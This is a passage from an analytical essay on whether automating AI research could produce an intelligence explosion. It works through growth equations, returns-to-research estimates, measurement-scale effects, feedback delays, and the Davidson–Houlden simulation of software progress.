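Further feedback loops can push the total up again. For example, AIs might design better chips or earn money to buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive when all the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where the equations give an infinite value.

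Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. So if r for software is below 1, software alone cannot sustain acceleration, but AI progress as a whole could still accelerate.

### Two worked examples

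If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. After each doubling of efficiency, the AIs produce 1.52 times as much research and the next improvement is 1.41 times as hard, so the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. The doubling time halves every ten doublings. Infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first.

If β is 0.75, r is 0.8. Research output still rises 1.52-fold with each doubling, but improvements become 1.68 times as hard, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the one before. The eleventh doubling takes about 2.8 times as long as the first.

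The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months. The middle row has β equal to λ.

| Returns to research (r) | Efficiency up 1,000-fold | Up a million-fold | Up a billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 5.6 years | 6.5 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 0.8 | 8.3 years | 32 years | 99 years |

When r is 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years. Something would stop the process before then. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite, and he treats the curves as describing a limited period of growth.

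The first column may matter more than the dates in the others. A thousandfold improvement takes 3.7 years in one case and 8.3 in the other, so even slowing growth can transform a field within a decade. When r is below 1, progress slows but never stops, as in Benthall's model.

Progress can also occur at very different speeds with the same r. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 0.97 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take about 29 times as long as the first, instead of 15 times. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, the difference between λ and β determines how sharply, and δ and the amount of computing power determine how long the first doubling takes.

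Most of the published argument is about the value of r. Epoch AI estimates that r is about 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are unusually good, but the uncertainty range includes values above 1.

### An early version with hardware

Ten years before Jones's article, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote equations in which AI researchers speed up their own progress. Chalmers's "speed explosion", a series of ever-shorter doublings, is a simplified form of Solomonoff's argument. The original also includes the money spent on AI, and the improvement comes from hardware instead of software.

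Solomonoff's model has two equations. In the first, the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, grows at a rate equal to yearly spending on AI multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose the constant so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. Once AIs have doubled the size of the community, computing power per dollar doubles every two years at that size.

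With any budget above zero, the community becomes infinite on a definite date. If one year's budget could buy, at the starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community, this happens in just under five years. With a tenth of that budget, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22. Cutting the budget by 99 per cent makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

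Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. He guessed that in 1985 the hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to $100 million, and a project that then spent $10 million a year would be about 11 years from the infinity. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down first, but still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those years.

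The explosion in this model comes from assuming that better hardware never gets harder to invent. Solomonoff's second equation is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 0, so any feedback is enough for acceleration. If we put a positive β into that equation and leave the spending equation unchanged, the community becomes infinite only if λ is greater than β, which is the same threshold as for software.

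Solomonoff also gave a reason to think λ could exceed 1 for machines. In a note added after the article, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts can share everything, while two scientists can share only what they can put into words. Ord and most others who apply Jones's equation to AI keep λ at 1 or below, as one would expect for human laboratories, though Jones allows any positive value. With β at 0.75, raising λ from 0.6 to 1.2 would raise r from 0.8 to 1.6. Solomonoff offered no measurements, but his argument is a reason to be cautious about applying values of λ from human research to AIs.

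### Steady growth as a knife-edge

Economists call a result a knife-edge when it holds only for one exact value of a parameter. Exponential growth in the AI version of Jones's equation is a knife-edge because it requires λ and β to be exactly equal. λ depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work and β on how fast the good ideas run out, and nobody has suggested a mechanism that would keep the two equal.

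Steady growth depends much less on the exact value of r in Jones's own model, because the human population grows independently of technology and r only changes technology's long-run growth rate. If the research workforce grows by 5 per cent a year, technology grows by 4 per cent a year when r is 0.8 and by 6 per cent when r is 1.2. If the workforce grows only because technology improves, an r of 0.8 leads to a slowdown and an r of 1.2 leads to an explosion.

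Jones had made a similar complaint about the models he wanted to replace. Romer's model needs β to be exactly 0, so that past discoveries help new research "in a very specific fashion", as Jones puts it. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on growth, was blunter about related models that needed exactly constant returns to capital. *Endogenous Growth* (Dalgaard and Kreiner, 2003) quotes him as writing that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

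Whether λ exactly equals β matters less over short periods. If λ exceeds β by 0.01, each doubling takes 0.7 per cent less time than the last, and after ten doublings the difference is 7 per cent. In real data, that would look like exponential growth. Ord lists the long-run growth for various exponents, and if β exceeds λ by only 0.001, efficiency grows as the thousandth power of time. That growth eventually falls behind every exponential curve, but efficiency has to double a thousand times before each doubling takes twice as long as it did at the start.

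### Exponents that change along the way

All these results assume that λ and β stay the same however far efficiency rises. Economists use constant exponents mainly because they make the equations easy to solve. Dalgaard and Kreiner make this point in reply to Solow. They show that steady growth requires only that the growth rate of knowledge settle above zero, and that many equations meet this condition.

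In their example, knowledge and researchers are both inputs to new discoveries. If knowledge can replace researchers easily enough, growth slows at first but never falls below a fixed percentage rate, even with no new researchers. If it can't, growth eventually depends on a growing workforce, as in Jones's model. The dividing line is still sharp, but steady growth now occurs across a range of values on one side of it.

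With constant exponents, any acceleration leads to infinite efficiency on a definite date, but under other equations growth can keep accelerating while efficiency stays finite. In Ord's counterexample, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of efficiency, A, which could happen if each AI researcher benefits slightly from having more colleagues. Efficiency then squares itself in equal periods, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

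Progress could also stop if the exponents change. With fixed exponents, power laws make each doubling harder by the same factor, so diminishing returns alone can never stop progress. Ord regards this as a by-product of the simple equation and notes that more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling.

This limits what we can conclude from any measurement of r. Whether growth reaches an infinite value depends on the equation over its whole range, and a strong stretch can outweigh a weak one elsewhere. Ord therefore counts an elasticity above 1 over some range as only limited evidence for an explosion.

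Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to vary and point out that acceleration may be temporary. Suppose that r is 1.2 for ten doublings and then falls to 0.8 because β rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The doubling time halves during the first stage, then lengthens, returning to its original length after about seven more doublings. By then, efficiency is about 100,000 times its original level.

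## How the choice of scale changes the exponents

Naam's square law compares a mind with another that is "twice as intelligent", but there is no agreed unit of intelligence to give that phrase a definite meaning. IQ scores don't provide one, because psychologists set the average at 100 by convention. A person with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as the average person, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. People can agree on which of two minds is more intelligent and still disagree about how to measure the difference.

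Suppose three minds took 1, 4 and 16 units of work to design, and they do 1, 2 and 4 units of design work a month. Three researchers accept these facts but score the minds differently.

| Scores given to the three minds | Difficulty exponent (k) | Output exponent (a) | a/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 4, 16 (the squares) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1.41, 2 (the square roots) | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

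In general, replacing I with I^m divides both exponents by m, because I^k is the same number as (I^m)^(k/m). The ratio a/k stays the same, so the change doesn't affect whether a is greater than k.

A difficulty exponent alone therefore doesn't show whether growth speeds up or slows down. The two researchers are describing the same minds, but the first reports Naam's square law and the second reports linear difficulty, the case in which Naam allowed for a takeoff. Growth slows down in both descriptions because the second researcher's output exponent is also half the first's.

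The ratio a/k can be interpreted without scoring the minds' intelligence. If a/k is 0.5, quadrupling the total design work done so far doubles the rate at which the newest mind works. Progress accelerates if doubling the total more than doubles the rate.

### Logarithmic scales

On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the original score adds one point, so scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 0, 1, 2 and 3. If difficulty grows as the square of the original score, each extra point multiplies the total work by four. Difficulty therefore grows exponentially on this scale, which sounds like a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

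Exponentially growing difficulty doesn't rule out an explosion on this scale, because design output also grows exponentially. Suppose that k is 1 and a is 1.2 on the original scale. Each point on the new scale then doubles the work but makes the designer 2.3 times as productive. Each point therefore takes only 0.87 times as long as the one before, which produces an explosion.

The exponential curve in Baumbart's spreadsheet levelled off partly because the spreadsheet combined exponential difficulty with design output that rises only in proportion to intelligence. That combination is possible, but anyone proposing it has to measure both quantities on the same scale.

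### Felten's chess argument

Felten's best-known evidence for diminishing returns depends on a logarithmic scale. In a January 2018 post for CITP, he plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the available game points. The ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance had grown exponentially.

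Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured this pattern in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. In chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times as much computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher. In the board game Go, it was associated with a rating 246 points higher.

Felten asked whether designing machines might be like chess. If a machine's performance as a designer rises with the logarithm of its intelligence, then a machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 is only twice as fast at designing as one with an intelligence of 1,000. Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than linear growth. Felten said we can't know whether machine design works this way, but he found diminishing returns like those in chess "very plausible".

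Ord pointed out in August 2026 that claims of linear progress in chess depend on the choice of Elo as the scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. A player with three times another's strength has three-to-one odds of winning. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives the conversion, in which every 400 Elo points multiply strength by ten.

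The table shows a program that gains 50 Elo points a year, which is Felten's estimate of the historical rate. It ignores draws.

| Years of progress | Elo points gained | Odds of beating the original program | Games won against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 12 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The same progress is linear in Elo, exponential in the odds, and almost over by the percentage of games won.

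We can convert the figures from Thompson and colleagues in the same way. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by four, so strength grows as computing power raised to an exponent of 0.6. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 when they trained programs to play two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, and calculated one of about 1.3 from someone else's experiments with the game Hex. All these results are straight lines when Elo is plotted against the logarithm of computing power, but when we measure strength instead, the returns to computing power diminish in Connect Four and increase in Hex.

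Felten had already heard this objection from readers. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he called the strength scale "ExpElo" and agreed that it makes exactly the same predictions as Elo. He added that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse. He still considered Elo more natural because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 Elo points wide.

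That is a good reason to use Elo for ranking chess players, but it isn't evidence of how much design work a better designer does. In Felten's equation, design output grows as the logarithm of intelligence, as Elo does with computing power. If design output instead grew as a power of intelligence, as strength does with computing power, an exponent of 0.6 would make intelligence grow as time to the power 2.5, and an exponent of 1.3 would make it explode. We can't learn from board games which of these applies to designing minds, especially as chess programs don't design their successors. Felten's example is enough to refute Good's claim that an explosion is "unquestionable", but it doesn't show that one is unlikely.

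Diminishing returns aren't always caused by the choice of scale. Thompson and colleagues also found that ten times as much computing power improves three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree. People who use forecasts care about degrees, so rescaling the error wouldn't make the extra computing more useful to them. In the feedback loop, the natural unit is the amount of design work a mind completes in a month.

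### What survives a change of scale

Ord works out which conclusions depend on the scale. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. Elo and strength are similar as long as nothing caps either. If one measure reaches infinity on a definite date, every similar measure does so on the same date.

For example, suppose that strength is 1 when one year remains before that date, 10 when a tenth of a year remains, 100 when a hundredth remains, and so on. The logarithm of strength rises by only 1 at each step, but infinitely many steps fit into the year, so the logarithm also becomes infinite.

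Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale. In Ord's example, efficiency squares itself in equal periods, giving 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, which is faster than exponential. Counted in doublings, the same sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential. Taking the base-2 logarithm of those counts gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear.

This makes an intelligence explosion harder to detect. The conclusion that still holds after a change of scale is about infinity, which no real quantity is likely to reach. People can look for accelerating growth in data, but a different scale can hide it. Suppose that strength grows at a rate proportional to its 1.2th power, so that it reaches infinity in a finite time. While strength rises from 2.7 to 148, the percentage growth rate of its natural logarithm falls by more than half, so someone who recorded only the logarithm would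 see percentage growth slowing throughout that period.

Percentage growth may not make sense on a logarithmic scale. Neumann and Gros note that adding a constant to every Elo rating changes no prediction, so a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 doesn't mean that a program's skill has doubled.

### Infinity at 100 per cent

Measures aren't similar if one can go to infinity while the other stops at a finite value. Ord's example is the average time between failures. An AI that does one task an hour and gets 90 per cent right fails every ten hours on average. At 99 per cent it fails every 100 hours, at 99.9 per cent every 1,000 hours, and at 100 per cent never. If its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month from 90 per cent, the time between failures reaches 100 hours in the ninth month and infinity in the tenth. That infinity means only that the AI has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

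*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes the same effect in chess. If a program's score, I, is 1 for perfect play, and programs reach perfect play in finite time, then rescoring them as 1/(1 − I) makes their score infinite at that point. The rescoring doesn't change how well they play. The same formula gives an infinite score to anyone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* also discusses a general measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1. It averages performance across all possible environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The maximum score of 1 doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because the formula that gives perfect chess an infinite score would also remove the limit from this scale. We can't tell how much room for improvement remains just from a scale having a maximum.

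Some limits are real, however. Felten cited research by the computer scientist Ken Regan suggesting that perfect chess would rate about 3,600 Elo, roughly 200 points above the best program on Felten's graph. Felten reasoned that a program that plays half its games without a mistake would at least draw those games against a perfect opponent. It would then score at least a quarter of the points, which puts it within 200 Elo points of perfect play. This limit applies whether progress is measured in Elo or in strength. In the Connect Four experiments by Neumann and Gros, ratings rose in a straight line until the programs came close to perfect play, then flattened.

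The time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It resembles the time between failures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model in which a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that fails 1 per cent of steps has a time horizon of about 69 steps, and one that fails 0.1 per cent has a horizon of about 690. If the error rate falls by a steady percentage each year, the time horizon grows exponentially. Ord notes that an AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

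The right measure depends partly on what people want from the AI. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, so the benefit stops growing at 100 per cent accuracy. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so the benefit can keep growing indefinitely. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considers only the first kind of benefit. He assumes that each right answer has a fixed value, so most of the gain comes soon after the AI overtakes people, even if its error rate keeps falling exponentially.

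### Shrinking gains on a capped test

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues against an intelligence explosion using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which the maximum score is 100%. According to El Louadi, the yearly gain in AI scores fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. He concludes that research effort has diminishing returns and that progress depends on ever-larger human investment.

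The scores can't support this conclusion, because gains on a test capped at 100 per cent must eventually shrink. An AI that started at 60 per cent and gained 16.1 points a year would pass 100 in the third year. Fogelson and colleagues report that scores on MMLU and similar tests follow an S-shaped curve as computing power is multiplied, with gains that are slow at the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again near the top.

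The highest practical score on MMLU is also below 100 per cent. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 of the questions and estimated that 6.49 per cent of the whole test contains errors, such as a wrong answer in the key or no correct option. In virology, 57 per cent of the checked questions were faulty. An AI that knew every subject perfectly might therefore score only about 93.5 per cent, or slightly more with lucky guesses or memorised answers.

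A small gain near that limit can be a large improvement. An AI that goes from 86.4 to 90 per cent gains 3.6 points, which reduces its distance from the limit of 93.5 per cent from 7.1 points to 3.5 and so eliminates about half of its avoidable mistakes. An AI that goes from 50 to 66.1 per cent gains 16.1 points but eliminates only 37 per cent of its avoidable mistakes.

Yearly gains in test scores can shrink while progress accelerates. If an AI's error rate starts at 40 per cent and falls to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth of its previous value in successive years, the gains are 20, 15 and 4.4 points. Steady or slowing progress would also produce shrinking gains near the top of the test, so El Louadi's figures can't be used to tell whether progress is accelerating, steady or slowing.

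He also assumes that in an intelligence explosion each improvement would take less effort than the last, which the earlier examples showed isn't necessary.

Returns may still be low. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation, if AI systems follow a standard pattern of improvement. That is a large increase whichever scale we choose. But the calculation holds the training method fixed, and the feedback loop also depends on how quickly AIs find better methods.

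### Comparing work instead of scores

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a criterion that doesn't need a number for "twice as intelligent". An AI passes if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less computation. Self-improvement is recursive only if this continues from one successor to the next.

The choice of scale also affects what counts as a "comparable" improvement. Suppose that a is 1, k is 1.5, and hardware is fixed, so that less computation also means less time. If comparable improvements are equal percentages, a mind four times as intelligent needs twice as long for its next 1 per cent and fails the test. If they are equal numbers of points, it needs only half as long for its next point and passes.

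Sunehag also points out that AIs can speed up progress without passing this test. Better AIs can help people write code and prepare training tasks faster, which increases the resources available for building the next system.

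## Why delays and limits matter as well as exponents

The growth equation assumes that every small gain in AI efficiency speeds up research at once. But a discovery helps with later research only after someone has built it into a working system, which can take months of training and testing. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. In August 2026 he showed that growth can't reach infinity on a definite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

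A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker works the same way. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. A smooth equation describes this well enough because the steps are short, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

In the earlier example with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the smooth equation gave infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years. If the exponents and the first doubling stay the same but gains take effect only at the end of each six-month turn, growth still accelerates. After six and a half years, efficiency is about 430,000 times its starting level, compared with a billion times in the smooth version. After seven and a half years it is about 10 million times the starting level, and it always remains finite because any period contains a finite number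 of turns and each turn adds a finite amount.

The doubling time doesn't show this difference. By the fifteenth turn, efficiency doubles about every two and a half months, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero, even though each turn still takes six months.

### Two conditions for infinity

Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into that time, and the AI's ability must eventually pass every level over those generations.

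Suppose each turn takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, and adds ten points of ability. If the first turn takes a year, ability passes every level within two years, even though the gains never get larger. If the turns never took less than a month, the same process would fail the first condition. If each gain were instead half the previous one, the process would fail the second condition, because ability would never rise by more than 20 points in total.

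If turns shorten too slowly, ability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per turn. In one of Ord's examples, the turns take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each turn multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. The total time grows without limit as turns are added, so ability never becomes infinite. But if ability starts at 1, the first three turns raise it to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth, which ends after just over two years, raises it to a number with 620 digits.

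Ord's contrasting example meets both conditions. The nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n of a point. This process reaches infinity, but it takes about a hundred years and gains only 69 points in the first fifty years. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what would happen within a period people care about. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speedup, with no further acceleration, could be dangerous because it would produce a decade of progress every year.

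### From human pace to machine pace

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. In seconds, an AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work. But if the model stays the same, these quick improvements probably run out early.

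If each turn improves the AI by a fixed percentage, he expects four phases:

- People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth accelerates.
- The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
- Improvements run out, and ability levels off.

For example, suppose that each turn doubles efficiency, the first takes a year, and each later turn is 10 per cent shorter. With no minimum length for a turn, efficiency would become infinite after ten years. If no turn can take less than a month, the turns stop getting shorter after about nine years, when efficiency is 17 million times its original level. Efficiency then doubles every month, a 4,096-fold increase each year, until it approaches a ceiling, so most of the increase still happens in a very short time.

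Adding more AI researchers may not shorten each round of AI improvement. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory, which couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers joined the team. They would have to find improvements, install them, test them and try again. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, because many calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones and researchers need each other's results.

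Jones's equation allows for duplication of effort, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a maximum to how much research effort people or AIs can use at once, which rises as the tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the maximum rises as fast as the AI workforce, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In this model, r above 1 is necessary for software to sustain acceleration but no longer sufficient.

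### Gain, hardening and delay

A model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats delay separately from the balance between better researchers and harder problems. It borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where the number is how many people each infected person infects on average. Here it measures whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller improvement in the next round:

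reproduction number = (gain from better AI × share that reaches the next system) / hardening of the problem

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI could make research 0.8 per cent more productive, but only three quarters of this benefit survives testing, training and deployment, so the actual gain is 0.6 per cent. If the same improvement makes the next one 0.5 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 1.2, and improvements amplify. If only half the benefit survives, the number is 0.8, and improvements fade.

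With constant exponents, this number equals r, because the gain corresponds to λ and the hardening to β. Like the condition from Cunningham and colleagues, it allows for benefits lost along the way. A laboratory with excellent AI researchers could still have a number below 1 if its tests or training runs couldn't keep up with them.

The delay limits how quickly improvements amplify, but it doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect whether they amplify. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and the delay is six months, a discovery that puts an AI 1 per cent ahead of its expected path can put it at most 1.2 per cent ahead six months later. More chips or staff could bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter delay or a higher reproduction number could raise the limit. This is consistent with Ord's result, since a fixed delay allows growth to accelerate but not to become infinite.

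The reproduction number can also fall as AI improves. Burtsev assumes that each approach to building AI has a limit and that improvements get rapidly harder near it. The table shows simulations with a six-month delay that differ only in the strength of the gain. The peak reproduction numbers follow from the model's formula. The model places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad human-level competence, halfway to the limit and superintelligence four fifths of the way.

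| Strength of the gain | Peak reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, improvements never amplify, but feedback still makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years earlier. In the third row, the number barely rises above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, yet the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 12 years instead of 72. So in this model, the threshold of 1 doesn't separate harmless feedback from dramatic change.

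Burtsev set the first row to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050 and chose the other values to illustrate different kinds of growth, so the model is not evidence about dates. Nobody has measured the gain or the share that gets through.

Improvements can also amplify across laboratories even when they wouldn't within any one of them. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined number is 1.1. An estimate of r from a single company could therefore miss some of the feedback.

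### Where improvement might stop

Ord lists several limits that could stop an intelligence explosion before AI became as intelligent as anything could be, which is where discussions sometimes assume it would end. Silicon chips might reach their limit long before computing in general does, and the best possible neural network might be far worse than some other kind of program. The AI might also lack training data for certain skills, especially those that people can't easily put into words.

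Some of these limits can rise. In Burtsev's model, a new method of building AI raises the limit and makes further improvement easier for a while, so progress could come in several bursts separated by slower periods.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, contains the most detailed estimate of how far software is from its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden start from an AI that can do all the research at an AI company, and guess that training it would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Their uncertainty range for this gap is 100 to 1 million times.

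They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible. People take in little data for the size of their brains, and much of it has nothing to do with AI research. They guess that more data would improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000, and better data by a factor of 3 to 300. Escaping the brain's physical constraints, using better learning rules and sharing information directly between AIs could add further gains. Multiplied together, their guesses give a total improvement of between ten thousand and a hundred trillion times. They cut the upper figure to ten billion, partly in case they had counted some gains twice.

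Together, the two gaps allow software to become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought counts each factor of ten as one year of AI progress, which puts the limit 6 to 16 years of progress away. The brain comparison makes it plausible that a lot of room remains, but the upper end of the range is mostly guesswork.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

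Davidson and Houlden used this distance in a simulation of what happens after AI takes over the research. The simulation replaces every human researcher with 30 AIs of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes that the company's computing power stays fixed and that nobody pauses the process for safety or legal checks. It has four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Range | Middle value | Main basis |
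|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 | Researchers' opinions and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past software progress, with several adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of AI progress | 11 | Comparison with human learning, and guesses |
| Effect of extra researchers | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Duplication of effort (λ = 0.6), halved because experiments also need computing power |

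The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes as an immediate effect of having so many fast researchers. In a survey of five AI researchers, direct estimates implied that progress would become about 10 times as fast, while separate estimates for each source of improvement implied 28 times. Forethought's economic model gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden used a lower central estimate because weaker AIs would already have found many of the easy improvements.

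The last input determines how strongly the pace of progress responds to the number of AI researchers. At 0.3, doubling that number makes progress 1.23 times as fast.

After the initial speed-up, the simulation uses r to calculate how long each doubling of software takes. The value of r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. An r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, while one that starts at 3.6 stays above 1 for 72 per cent of them. Forethought acknowledges that returns might instead collapse early or stay high until software is close to the limit.

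Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of runs, more than three years of AI progress fitted into one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years did. These years are measured at the recent pace of progress from software and computing power together, so three years of progress in one means software alone improves six times as fast as before.

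Forethought also tested the effect of training delays. If progress accelerates, training runs must get shorter, so developers have to use some efficiency gains to train faster instead of making the AI more capable. Forethought assumed that each doubling of the pace takes one extra doubling of software. The results hardly changed. But training time can keep falling in this version, so it doesn't test the minimum generation time that Ord expects.

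### When r is misleading

The simulation's rules show why r alone doesn't determine how large a burst will be. Suppose the initial speed-up is 8 and r starts at 2.4, but the limits are only two years of progress away. If we count a year of AI progress as eight doublings of software, as the simulation's assumptions imply, the AI makes those two years' progress in about four months and then stops.

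If r starts at 0.9 and the limits are 11 years of progress away, software progress slows from the first doubling onwards, but the first year still brings about two and a half years of AI progress. At the end of that year, software is improving almost three times as fast as it was before AI took over. With an initial speed-up of 32, the first year brings more than four years of progress.

The second case produces a larger total gain than the first, even though it isn't an intelligence explosion. Even if Naam is right that difficulty grows faster than ability, it wouldn't follow that automating AI research would change little.

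Much larger gains need both high returns and distant limits. Under Forethought's ranges, r starts above 1 in about 58 per cent of runs, and in 60 per cent the limits are more than ten years of progress away. Both are true in about 35 per cent, and some of those runs still slow down too early to fit ten years of progress into one year.

### How firm the estimates are

On LessWrong, a reader objected that the forecast was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs justified. One input was a guess that better learning rules could improve on the brain by a factor of 3 to 30, and the reader asked why the upper figure wasn't 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits don't rule out such numbers. The reader also worried that people who saw only the results would assume the evidence behind them was much stronger.

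Davidson replied that the model was simple, only four lines of code, and that most of the paper's length came from trying to estimate the inputs. He agreed that the distance to the limits was even more uncertain than the simulation allowed. But he argued that writing the assumptions as equations made it easier for others to see what followed from them and to try their own numbers. He also added stronger warnings about guesswork and removed the word "exactly" from the description of what the paper forecast.

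Another reader thought the upper limit might be too low, so Davidson reran the simulation with a limit a million times higher. The chance of making more than three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of making more than ten rose by roughly ten percentage points. The 20 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on a guess about the limits of software. The 60 per cent figure doesn't, but it does depend on the initial speed-up and on r. The estimate of the speed-up is based partly on the opinions of a few researchers about a situation none of them has seen.

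## What other industries and organisations show

AI companies have only a short record of research and its results. Chip makers, plant breeders and drug companies have decades of records, so economists have used those records to measure how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues assembled the best-known evidence of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). (Jones is the economist behind the research equation.) In a 2017 working paper with the same title, they define research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 plant breeders once raised a crop's yield by 2 per cent a year and the same growth now takes 200, research productivity has halved.

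A team that added two bushels an acre every year would also show falling research productivity, because two bushels is a shrinking percentage of a growing yield. Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

They usually estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of male graduates. This counts spending on equipment as if it paid for more researchers, and it gives less able researchers less weight if they earn less.

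### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 per cent a year. It held fairly steadily from 1971 to 2014, but maintaining that growth rate took 18 times as many researchers at the main chip companies and their equipment suppliers in 2014 as in 1971.

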